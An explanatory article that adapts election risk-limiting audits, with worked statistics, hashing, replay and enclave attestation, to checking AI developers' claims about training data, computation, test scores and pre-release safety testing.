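# Statistical audits for verifying that AI training and evaluation were done as claimed

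## What claims do AI developers make, and why is it hard to check them?

AI developers, the companies and labs that train and test AI models, publish claims about the data a model learned from, how they trained it, its test scores and the safety checks they ran before release. Outsiders mostly take these claims on trust, but a statistical audit can test them. An auditor (a hired firm, a public body or any member of the public) draws a random sample from the records behind a claim, checks the sample thoroughly and calculates the probability that a false claim would have passed this check.

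The idea comes from elections. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, continuing to a full hand count if necessary. Even if the counting software is faulty or malicious, the audit will probably catch a wrong result, provided that the paper record is complete and nobody could predict which ballots would be drawn. Much of the difficulty in auditing an AI company is finding something that can take the place of paper ballots.

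Checking developers' claims is now a practical problem because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against standards.

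According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, partly because companies are protecting trade secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the index had since changed its questions and added companies. IBM scored highest, with 95. A high score shows only that a company discloses a lot, and what it discloses could still be false.

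### A small training run

Suppose a developer trains a small language model on 100,000 documents. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces. The developer starts with random weights and feeds in the documents in batches of 100. For each batch, a program measures how badly the model predicts the text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Each update is called a training step. The run ends after 1,000 steps, when the model has gone through every document once.

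Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a system for recording and spot-checking training runs, write a step as a function:

(new weights, new optimizer state) = f(old weights, old optimizer state, batch)

The optimizer state is a set of running figures the program uses to decide how far to move each weight. Anyone with the three inputs and the code for f can, in principle, recompute the step.

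Every ten steps the developer saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimizer state and whatever else the program needs to resume from that point. Counting the starting state, the run leaves 101 checkpoints, with 100 stretches of ten steps between them. The developer then releases the model and makes five claims:

1. The model learned from the 100,000 documents on a published list.
2. None of the 500 questions in a well-known test was in the training data.
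3. Training took 1,000 steps, with the published settings, on eight chips for ten hours.
4. The finished model answered 410 of the 500 test questions correctly, or 82%.
5. A team checked the model for dangerous answers before release, and customers are now using the same model that the team checked.

Developers of large models make claims of all five kinds. Outsiders can examine different things depending on how a model is released. Customers of a closed model send requests and receive its output through an interface called an API. An open-weight release adds the weights and architecture. Only open training, as Liu and Sharma call it, also provides the training data, procedure and settings.

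### Why the published evidence does not settle the claims

In Europe, the main public evidence of what data a developer used is a summary that the EU's AI Act requires. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and more than a billion images. Anthropic names a few large sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. For pages that its own crawler collected, it describes the kinds of site in general terms and gives the domains as ".com, .org, and .net", alongside sites from various countries. Readers cannot tell from the summary whether a particular book or website was in the training data.

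The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to list the websites they collected content from, by domain name ("example.com"). The list must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected, though small firms can give a shorter one. A list that meets this requirement still leaves out most domains and every individual work. The Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, and it rules out checks by the AI Office, the EU's enforcement body, on whether a developer used specific content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that finds and grades these summaries, had located 80 of them and was missing summaries for 46 models that it believes need one. It gave the Claude Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The AI Office can demand more information than developers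 make public, and it sent them its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

An outside auditor can query the model itself instead of relying on the developer's documents, but this gives only limited information about its training data. A model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it on request, as Shen, Liu and colleagues explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). If the auditor already has a candidate document, statistical tests can give some evidence that the model trained on it, for example by comparing the probability the model assigns to that document with the probability it assigns to similar documents it was not trained on.

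Claims about data that a developer did not use are much harder to check, because the auditor has no candidate document to test. Shen and colleagues distinguish whether the developer really used the items on a disclosed list from whether the list is complete. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has little chance of showing that something is missing. In the small run, the auditor would need to search all 100,000 documents for the test questions, and would then need some assurance that the developer had not used any other documents.

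A model that has seen a test's questions in training may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. A model's behaviour can wrongly suggest either that a passage was in its training data or that it wasn't. Shen and colleagues point out that models sometimes produce, word for word, a passage that was never in their training data.

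Outsiders depend on technical reports and on system cards or model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, for information about the training process and the amount of computation used. These documents can contain little detail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers training data and process in less than a page. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late. Developers can also stop disclosing information they previously shared. AI21 Labs gave a figure for its training computation in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but withheld it in 2025.

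A published figure for training computation would still need to be verified, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, wrote that developers had no mechanism for proving that they had used the computation a model requires. Training the model again to see whether the same weights come out would take about as much computation as the original run. It would also often fail even for an honest developer, because the same code and data can yield different weights each time, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Publishing the full training procedure therefore does not prove that it produced the model. Good performance does not prove this either, because a developer can depart from its declared process and still end up with a model that behaves as expected. *OVIG* (2026) identifies this gap in checks on final behaviour.

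Anyone with API access can often rerun an evaluation by putting the same questions to the same model, but the score also depends on the wording of the prompts, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the grading rule. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise test conditions or reveals whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Suppose an outsider repeats the 500-question test and gets 396 right answers instead of 410. The outsider cannot tell whether the developer inflated its score, allowed the model more time, reported the best of eight runs, or got a higher score by chance. Developers also decide who gets access and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that API access alone is too little for many rigorous audits.

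A developer's claim about a safety check means both that somebody did the check and that the model they checked is the one now in use. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports that, based on its own assessments, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. A customer can probe those protections through the API but cannot watch the assessments or confirm that the model answering today is the one assessed. Aguirre and Millet describe a developer that submits one model to an auditor, gets its certificate and puts a different model into service. Such a switch can also be accidental, because developers update their systems often and a team can release the wrong version.

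### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a developer "really did" its safety testing may be asking whether the testing happened at all, whether the developer did it as described, or whether it was good enough.

In the small run, the team may have skipped the check for dangerous answers. It may also have done the check differently from how the developer described it, for example by using an earlier checkpoint or leaving out the requests that the model handled worst. Even a check done exactly as the developer reported would be nearly worthless if it consisted of ten easy requests.

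A statistical audit can help determine whether the work happened and matched the description, but not whether ten easy requests were enough. Deciding that requires a standard and judgement about risk. Reuel and colleagues make a similar distinction between verification, which tests claims about a system, and assessment, which examines its capabilities and risks.

Food labels show that checking a description's accuracy is useful in itself, but does not happen automatically. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency did not have to decide what a healthy diet is to find this, but it later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

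### Fingerprints, replay and sealed hardware

An auditor who samples the records of a training run needs to be sure that the developer cannot secretly rewrite them after learning which ones the auditor wants to see. The developer can provide this assurance by first publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data it can reveal later. Commitments are usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

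Suppose the developer publishes the fingerprint of its document list in March and an auditor asks for the list in June. The developer has to produce the March list, because an edited version will not match the fingerprint. But a match does not show that the March list was accurate, since the developer could have fingerprinted a false list just as easily.

A Merkle tree extends this to many items at once. Suppose the developer keeps one record for each of its 1,000 steps, with fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, then publishes that hash. If an auditor later picks step 427, the developer hands over only that record and at most ten other hashes, so the other 999 records stay private. The auditor uses the record and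 these hashes to recompute the published hash. If the result matches, the record is the one the developer committed to.

The auditor still has to check whether the record is true, and the most direct way is replay. To check step 427, the auditor loads the checkpoint saved after step 420, reruns steps 421 to 430 with the recorded documents and settings, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved after step 430. This takes 1% of the original run's compute. If the developer added an undeclared batch during those steps, the recomputed weights should differ from the saved ones.

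Two runs of the same computation may give slightly different results, because chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Exact replay is difficult to arrange in training systems built for speed, according to *OVIG*, and the techniques that make it possible can raise costs. An auditor who accepts small differences has to decide how small, and a dishonest developer can exploit whatever difference the auditor allows.

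Replay also requires someone to handle the weights and the data, which developers guard closely. One way to address this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". It is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its memory or interfering with the program inside. The chip can also produce an attestation by taking a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signing it with a secret key built into the hardware. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program that was supposed to run.

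Schnabl and colleagues used this to test a model inside an enclave and publish a signed statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. However, everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in their prototype, and researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. An attestation also covers only what ran inside the enclave, so the signature on the score would still be valid if the developer had obtained the questions some other way and trained its model on them beforehand.

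## How does a risk-limiting audit check an election?

A risk-limiting audit is a hypothesis test. The auditors start with the hypothesis that the reported winner really lost, then look for strong evidence against it in the ballots they draw. For a contest between two candidates, the hypothesis is p ≤ 1/2, where p is the reported winner's true share of the vote (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020, *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*). If the auditors can reject this hypothesis, they confirm the result.

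Weak evidence for the reported winner is therefore enough reason to count every ballot by hand, even if auditors have found no fault in the machines. Here, a "wrong" result is one that differs from what a full hand count of the paper ballots would show, so the audit provides little assurance if someone has already altered or removed ballots.

### What the risk limit means

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever made it wrong. If the limit is 5% and the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the outcome.

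A 5% risk limit means that a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit, not that a result that passed has a 5% chance of being wrong. The probability comes from the random draw of ballots. The reported outcome either matches the full count or it doesn't, and "there is no probability about it", as Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) put it in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*. Suppose officials audit 1,000 contests at a 5% limit and the machines got 20 of them wrong. On average at most one of those 20 would pass, so a result that passed would very probably be right. If the machines had got all 1,000 wrong, up to 50 would pass on average under the same 5% limit, and every result that passed would be wrong.

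To calculate the probability that a particular outcome is wrong, an auditor must first judge, before seeing any ballots, how likely each vote share is. Huang and colleagues call the resulting figure the upset probability and warn that it is not the risk.

The audit also cannot overturn a correct result, provided that people count accurately, because officials change the outcome only after a full hand count.

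### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

In a ballot-polling audit, people draw paper ballots at random and read the votes on them, without using the machine's record of each ballot. The most popular method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*. Suppose that 100,000 people voted, that the machines reported 55,000 votes for Alice and 45,000 for Bob, and that the risk limit is 5%. The auditors keep a running score:

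1. Set the score to 1.
2. Draw one ballot at random from all 100,000, read it and put it back.
3. If the vote is for Alice, multiply the score by 1.1. If it is for Bob, multiply the score by 0.9.
4. If the score has reached 20, stop and confirm that Alice won. Otherwise draw another ballot.

If the first four ballots are for Alice, Alice, Bob and Alice, the score goes to 1.1, 1.21, 1.089 and about 1.198. The quickest possible audit would draw 32 votes for Alice in a row.

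Each multiplier is the probability of drawing that ballot if the reported result is right, divided by the probability of drawing it in a tie. For an Alice ballot this is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and for a Bob ballot it is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The score is therefore how many times more probable the sample is under the reported result than under a tie. The stopping point of 20 is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit, and with a 1% limit it would be 100. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of test in the 1940s.

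### Why a false result rarely reaches 20

Suppose the contest was really a tie, so the machines were wrong to report that Alice won. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9. Those two numbers average to 1, so the score's expected value stays at 1 however many ballots the auditors draw. If Bob really won, the expected value falls. For example, if Alice's true share was 48%, each ballot multiplies the expected value by 0.48 × 1.1 + 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.996.

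Suppose we audit 1,000 tied contests separately. Each audit starts with a score of 1, so the scores add up to 1,000, and on average they still add up to 1,000 as the audits continue. This remains true if we freeze each score once it reaches 20, because further draws would not have changed the average total. Scores are never negative, so if more than 50 audits reached 20 on average, those audits alone would bring the average total above 1,000. Therefore, on average, at most 50 of the 1,000 audits, or 5%, can ever reach 20.

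A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, and the general form of this argument is Ville's inequality. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, use it to show that a nonnegative martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For example, a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty dollars, whatever betting system they use.

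### How many ballots the audit needs

If the reported result is right, the score tends to grow. Growth by multiplication is easier to follow in logarithms, because each ballot then adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying. A vote for Alice adds ln 1.1 and a vote for Bob adds ln 0.9, which is negative. The average gain per ballot is

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 = 0.005008.

The score has to climb from ln 1, which is 0, to ln 20, which is 2.9957. Dividing 2.9957 by 0.005008 gives 598 ballots. The last ballot usually carries the score a little past 20, so the formula that Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, take from the original method adds half of ln 1.1 to the distance:

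(ln 20 + 0.5 × ln 1.1) / 0.005008 ≈ 608 ballots.

This is an average, and some audits take much longer. To have a 90% chance of finishing after one large draw, auditors need about two to four times the average sample, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018).

This calculation does not use the total number of ballots in the contest. A random draw produces a vote for Alice 55% of the time whether there are 100,000 ballots or 10 million, so each ballot drawn provides the same amount of evidence. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots would have been enough, at a 10% risk limit, to audit the 2008 presidential election in California, where 13.7 million people voted and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote. Setting each drawn ballot aside instead of putting it back saves some work, but Huang and colleagues say the difference is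 small unless auditors sample a substantial share of all the ballots, such as 20%. In a contest with 1,000 ballots, a sample of 608 would be 61% of the total.

The margin matters far more. When the margin m is small, the average gain per ballot is close to m²/2, so the average number of ballots needed is close to 2 × ln 20 / m². Halving Alice's lead from 10 points to 5 therefore raises that number from about 600 to about 2,400.

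BRAVO can also examine more ballots than necessary when the machines report the right winner but overstate the winner's share. Suppose Alice really received 52% of the vote. The average gain per ballot becomes 0.52 × ln 1.1 + 0.48 × ln 0.9, which is slightly negative, so the score tends to shrink even though Alice won. In an example from *ClipAudit* (2017), the machines report a 60–40 win as 70–30, and BRAVO would very probably examine all 50,000 ballots. The extra work does not raise the risk of confirming a loser. Lindeman and Stark reduce the problem by calculating the multipliers from a share slightly below the reported one. The simpler rule in *ClipAudit* does not use the reported shares, but it needs about 20% more ballots in a 60–40 contest that the machines reported correctly.

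### Checking each ballot against the machine's record

A ballot-comparison audit needs far fewer ballots because it also uses what the machine recorded for each one. The auditors first check that the individual records add up to the announced totals. They then pick records at random, find the matching paper ballots and check whether a person reads the same votes on them as the machine recorded. This works only if the system keeps a record of every ballot and the auditors can find the paper ballot that matches each record.

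Alice's reported lead is 10,000 votes. If Bob really won or tied, errors in the records must account for the entire lead. A single wrong record can add at most two votes to it, which happens when the machine records a vote for Bob as one for Alice. At least 5,000 records, or 5% of the total, would therefore have to be wrong. Each random draw would then have at least a 5% chance of finding a wrong record, and the chance of finding none in 59 draws would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

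In a comparison audit, a reported outcome with a margin of m can be wrong only if at least a fraction m/2 of the records are wrong. The audit needs about ln 20 divided by m/2, or 6/m, draws, so halving the margin only doubles the sample. If the election was counted perfectly, every ballot drawn matches its record. In a polling audit, even a perfectly counted election produces a mixture of votes for both candidates, and the auditors have to distinguish a small lead from chance variation in the sample. That variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting half the lead takes four times as many ballots.

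Real audits have to allow for occasional errors, such as a machine missing a faint mark. For a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule stops the audit after 4.8/m ballots if there are no discrepancies. The 4.8 is 2 × 1.039 × ln 10, where the 1.039 lets the audit continue after a serious discrepancy instead of going straight to a full count. At a 5% limit, the same formula gives about 6.23/m, or 63 ballots for Alice's contest, compared with an average of 608 for polling.

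| Reported margin | Polling audit, average ballots | Comparison audit, ballots if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 153 | 32 |
| 10% | 608 | 63 |
| 5% | about 2,400 | 125 |
| 2% | about 15,000 | 312 |
| 1% | about 60,000 | 623 |

These figures use a 5% risk limit and assume that the reported shares are correct. The polling figures use the formula in Blom and colleagues, and the comparison figures use Lindeman and Stark's rule.

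Errors that favoured the reported winner increase the sample. At a 10% margin and a 10% risk limit, a ballot on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 14 ballots to the sample, and a vote it switched from the loser to the winner adds 70. Errors in the other direction reduce the sample, but by less.

In Merced County, California, a comparison audit in 2011 confirmed the outcome of a mayoral contest with a margin of about 2.7%. The county's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student wrote software to read the images. Auditors compared 198 randomly chosen ballots with the software's readings and found no differences. The software's count showed the same winners as the official count, so confirming its outcome also confirmed the official one.

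Auditors can also use one sample to check several contests. Ottoboni and colleagues explain that auditors can keep the 5% limit for each contest, however many there are, if they stop only once every contest has passed. A contest with a wrong winner has at most a 5% chance of passing, so if any winner is wrong, the chance that every contest passes is also at most 5%.

### Looking after every ballot

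An ordinary statistical test fixes the sample size in advance. If an auditor ran such a test at the 5% level after every ballot and stopped at the first pass, each test would give a false result another chance to pass, and more than 5% of false results would eventually do so. BRAVO avoids this because Ville's inequality limits the chance that a false result's score *ever* reaches 20. Auditors can therefore check the score after each ballot, after each hundred or whenever they like.

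Waudby-Smith and colleagues present the same idea as a confidence sequence, a running estimate of the winner's share. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true share if someone calculates it once, from a sample of fixed size. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every ballot, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true share. To build one, the auditors keep a separate score against each possible share for Alice and discard a share when its score reaches 20. The shares that remain form the interval. Once the whole interval lies above 50%, the auditors can confirm Alice's win, and they can still draw more ballots for extra assurance without raising the risk limit.

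One of their simulated contests has 2,750 votes for Alice and 2,250 for Bob, again a 55 to 45 split. Their method for using the reported totals starts with the same multipliers, 1.1 and 0.9, and adjusts them as auditors remove ballots from the pile. Another version spreads its bets over many possible margins, so the auditors do not need accurate vote totals at the start.

Auditors usually draw ballots in batches, called rounds. BRAVO needs the fewest ballots on average when auditors draw one at a time, but other methods can do better when the first round is large. According to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), researchers have proved that one such method, MINERVA, limits the risk if auditors fix the schedule of rounds beforehand. The PROVIDENCE method is designed for more flexible rounds, and Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used it in an audit.

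### When the evidence stays weak

If the score never reaches 20, the auditors eventually count every ballot. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that officials can switch to a full hand count at any point and for any reason without increasing the risk that a wrong result stands. Huang and colleagues suggest setting a maximum sample size in advance. In the version that Lindeman and Stark describe, auditors also switch to a full count if the score falls below 0.011. If the winner's true share is at least as large as the share used to set the multipliers, this rule has at most a 1% chance of causing an unnecessary count.

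A risk-limiting audit needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough to stop, and a full count for when it isn't. Many US states had laws that required officials to count a fixed percentage of precincts and then stop, which does not limit the risk of accepting a wrong outcome. Hall and colleagues explain that earlier statistical methods focused on how large a sample had to be to find at least one error if the outcome was wrong. But almost any large sample of hand-marked ballots contains some discrepancy, so officials who find one still don't know whether they can safely stop.

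Risk-limiting audits can be hard to run when the voting system is complicated, as it is for the Australian Senate. Voters rank candidates, sometimes more than 150, and a computer eliminates candidates and transfers votes over hundreds of rounds. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (Chilingirian, Perumal and colleagues, 2016) describes a Victorian seat in 2013 that the winner appeared to have taken by 51,758 votes, although changing 2,595 ballots in an earlier part of the count would have given the seat to someone else. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the smallest such change for every contest, and a full hand count of millions of these ballots is infeasible. The paper offers several alternative audits but does not prove that any of them limits the risk. Auditing an AI test score in this way also requires a known margin and a full check that people can carry out.

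### The first four audits in California

In 2008, Hall and colleagues ran four audits in three California counties. They believed these were the first risk-limiting audits of live elections. They chose a risk limit of 25%, much looser than the 5% in Alice's contest, because they mainly wanted to learn how to run such audits. With that limit, a wrong outcome would have had at least a 75% chance of leading to a full count.

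| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Ballots audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 6,157 | 5.1% | 4,336 |
| Yolo County, Measure W | 36,418 | 51.4% | 2,585 |
| Marin County, Measure B | 121,295 | 19.1% | 3,347 |
| Santa Cruz County, supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 7,105 |

The samples were large for such a loose limit because the auditors counted whole batches of ballots, and a sample of batches can easily miss errors that are concentrated in a few of them. In the Measure A contest, errors in a single batch could have changed the result, so the team sampled six of the eight batches from polling places and six of the eight that came by post. If only one batch was bad, it had a 2 in 8 chance of being left out, which gave the 25% limit. Lindeman and Stark later wrote that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 randomly chosen ballots as from 100 randomly chosen precincts.

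The hand count for Measure A took one and three-quarter days and cost only $1,501, or 35 cents a ballot, not including the statistician's time. In Yolo County, the team found one error that increased the margin and one that decreased it. None of the three audits, the one in Yolo and the two in Marin, needed a full count.

In Yolo, importing and editing the election results and doing the statistics took considerably longer than counting the ballots. The Marin system could not report vote totals for each batch of postal ballots in the Measure B contest, so the team had to assume the worst possible error in every batch, which made the sample larger. Hall and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time were too complex for routine large-scale use. Colorado completed the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, using better methods.

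### Counting the ballots before the audit

Even an audit that examines only a few hundred ballots needs a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each box or batch. Without it, auditors cannot give every ballot an equal chance of being drawn. Suppose one box holds 49 ballots for Alice and another holds 51 for Bob. If the manifest swaps the two numbers, the auditors will draw from Alice's box 51% of the time, and Alice will seem to have won by two points when she lost by two. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) uses this example to show that manifest errors about as large as the margin can make the risk limit meaningless.

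Officials should not simply copy the sheet counts from the machines they are auditing, so they usually count the sheets in every batch by hand, which means handling every ballot in the election. This preparation grows with the electorate, even though the sample may hardly grow. In a model of audit times by Fuller and colleagues, preparation takes up 95% to 99% of the total time in large states at moderate margins.

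Ottoboni and colleagues had already proposed a way to audit without a manifest. Poll workers give each ballot an independent 1% chance of being included in the sample, and they can start on election night. If the reported results of the 2016 presidential election were right, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the winner in 42 states at a 5% risk limit. But the sample still grows in proportion to the number of ballots cast.

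Fuller and colleagues instead check the machines' batch sizes by sampling. Officials first estimate the size of every batch without relying on the software, by weighing the ballots or measuring the stacks. They compare the machines' figures with these estimates to rule out large errors. They then choose some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be chosen, and count the sheets in those exactly. If the machines' figures for all of these batches are close enough to the counts, the remaining errors are probably too small to matter. The auditors set aside part of the risk limit for the chance that this check misses something, and part of the margin for small errors that remain, which makes the later sample of votes larger.

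For a comparison audit of California's 16 million ballots at a 3% margin, the model predicts that officials would count about 21,000 sheets for the manifest instead of all 16 million, but would compare 836 ballots with the machine records instead of 263. The whole audit would take about 32 hours of work instead of the old method's roughly 14,000, a reduction by a factor of about 438. For a polling audit of the same contest, the factor is 27. The method is called "sublinear" because the work grows more slowly than the number of ballots.

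They also propose a new kind of comparison audit for machines that print an identifying number on each ballot but drop the ballots into a bin in random order. Finding the ballot for a chosen record could mean searching a whole batch, so auditors pick a ballot first and then look up its record. A dishonest system could exploit this by printing the same number on many ballots, leaving false records that auditors would never look up because they match no ballot. Auditors therefore also check the sample for repeated numbers. In Connecticut, with 1.7 million ballots and a 1% margin, this audit would require 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods. However, it saves less preparation. With the new manifest check, the California audit at a 3% margin would be about 10 times faster, rather than 438 times.

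All these savings are calculated from simulations and estimated handling times, such as 35 seconds to pull out a ballot. They shrink in close contests. For a comparison audit in California at a 0.5% margin, the reduction is 41-fold. For polling audits with fewer than a million ballots and a margin of 1% or less, officials would still have to count the sheets in every batch.

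## How can the public check a count without trusting the counters?

A risk-limiting audit compares a reported result with the paper ballots. This gives the public little reason to trust the result if someone has tampered with the ballots, an official chose which ones to examine, or nobody outside the election office could watch. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues assume that voters, officials and equipment makers may all be dishonest, so a result has to rest on evidence any observer can check. Ballot secrecy limits what officials can publish, because voters must not be able to prove how they voted, even if they want to. Otherwise, others could buy their votes or threaten them.

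### Software independence

In 2004, a programming error in the voting machines of Carteret County, North Carolina, caused the permanent loss of more than 4,000 votes. Two years later, misconfigured scanners in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, miscounted postal ballots in every contest of a primary and gave the wrong result in two. Officials in Iowa still had the paper ballots, so they recounted them by hand and corrected the results. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) cites both cases as reasons not to rely on software alone.

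Rivest and Wack proposed in 2006 that voting systems should be software independent, meaning that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A fault that changes the winner must therefore leave a trace outside the software, such as on paper. If officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again, as they did in Iowa, the system is strongly software independent. Without software independence, nobody can be more confident in the outcome than in the software, as *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains. The US voluntary guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle in February 2021 and extended it to hardware, according to *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023).

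*A Declaration of Software Independence* raises two questions that the definition leaves open: what counts as detecting an error, and what rules out a system that sounds an alarm after every election, even when the result is right. Benaloh and colleagues add that a trace of an error is useless if nobody looks for it. A risk-limiting audit makes sure that somebody looks, but it cannot show that the paper records are trustworthy.

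### Checking the paper first

Suppose Alice received 49,000 of 100,000 votes, but someone replaces 6,000 of Bob's ballots with forged ones for Alice before the scanners count them. The scanners correctly report 55,000 votes for Alice. A ballot-polling audit would typically confirm her win after checking about 600 ballots, and a full hand count would confirm it too, because both treat the forged ballots as real. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, call a risk-limiting audit of unreliable paper "security theater".

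Officials therefore need a compliance audit first, to establish whether the paper record is complete and they kept it safe. Auditors check that the number of ballots printed equals the number that came back voted, unused or spoiled, and compare the totals with the register of people who voted. A one-for-one swap like the one above can leave these totals unchanged, so auditors also examine the physical security of the ballots and the logs of who held them.

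An election fails this audit if the auditors do not find strong evidence that officials followed the procedures, even if there is no sign of tampering. Benaloh and colleagues say that officials should then declare no winner and run the election again. They note that the law in many US states seems to conflict with this, because it treats a hand count of the paper as the correct result even when the paper is known to be compromised.

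Stark and Wagner's idea of an evidence-based election combines the two audits. It requires officials to produce convincing evidence that the reported winner won. Keeping paper ballots is not enough to meet this standard. In 2016, about three-quarters of American voters used systems that produced a paper record they could check, but Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate rules for protecting that record and proving it was intact. An AI developer's training log needs the same kind of check because the developer both writes and stores it.

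### Drawing the sample in public

Officials publish the ballot manifest before the draw. For a comparison audit, they must also publish the machines' results for each ballot or batch before the draw. Hall and colleagues make this timing a condition of any such audit. If officials knew which ballots the auditors would examine, they could make those records accurate and falsify the rest. Mohanty and colleagues also propose setting the risk limit in law beforehand, so that auditors cannot apply a weaker standard to a particular contest.

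Observers can then roll ten-sided dice in public. The digits form a seed, which a published program turns into a long list of random-looking numbers between 0 and 1. If the program produces 0.427176 and there are 100,000 ballots, the auditors multiply the two, round up and look for ballot 42,718. With 500 ballots in each box, this is the 218th ballot in box 86. Anyone can run the program with the same seed and check that the auditors pulled the right ballots. Officials must choose the seed only once, or they could keep rolling until the list missed the ballots they wanted to hide.

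Public dice rolls are the most common way to choose the random sample, according to *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections* (Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer), a report on a seminar of election experts in October 2025. The participants discussed the danger that someone biases or predicts the sample, and the danger that someone falsely claims it was biased. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) lists other sources of randomness, including a hash of stock prices on an agreed future date and a combination of numbers that several independent parties committed to earlier.

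Benaloh and colleagues want one person to be able to watch enough of the audit to be convinced by it. Nobody could do that if ten teams worked in separate offices for four days. An audit that needs fewer ballots is therefore easier to watch as well as cheaper.

### Following a vote from start to finish

Voters in a paper election have to rely on other people to look after their ballots. In an end-to-end verifiable election, they can follow their own votes through three checks:

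- Cast as intended: the voter can check that the system recorded the choice she made.
- Recorded as cast: the voter can check that this record reached the public list of votes unchanged.
- Tallied as recorded: anyone can check that the total correctly includes every vote on the list.

Typically, a machine encrypts the vote and gives the voter a receipt showing the encrypted version or a fingerprint of it. Officials post all the encrypted votes on a public website, where she can look for hers. The receipt does not reveal her choice, so she cannot use it to sell her vote.

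Officials can count these votes without decrypting them individually. In a common method called exponential ElGamal, the machine encrypts a vote v, which is 1 for Alice and 0 for anyone else, as a pair of numbers:

(gʳ, gᵛ × Kʳ)

Here g and K are public numbers, r is a new random number for each vote, and the arithmetic takes place within a large finite set of numbers. Multiplying two encrypted votes part by part adds the exponents, which gives a valid encryption of the sum of the two votes. Anyone can therefore multiply all the posted votes to get an encryption of Alice's total, and the officials decrypt only that total. Microsoft's free ElectionGuard software uses a variant of this method, according to *MERGE* (2024).

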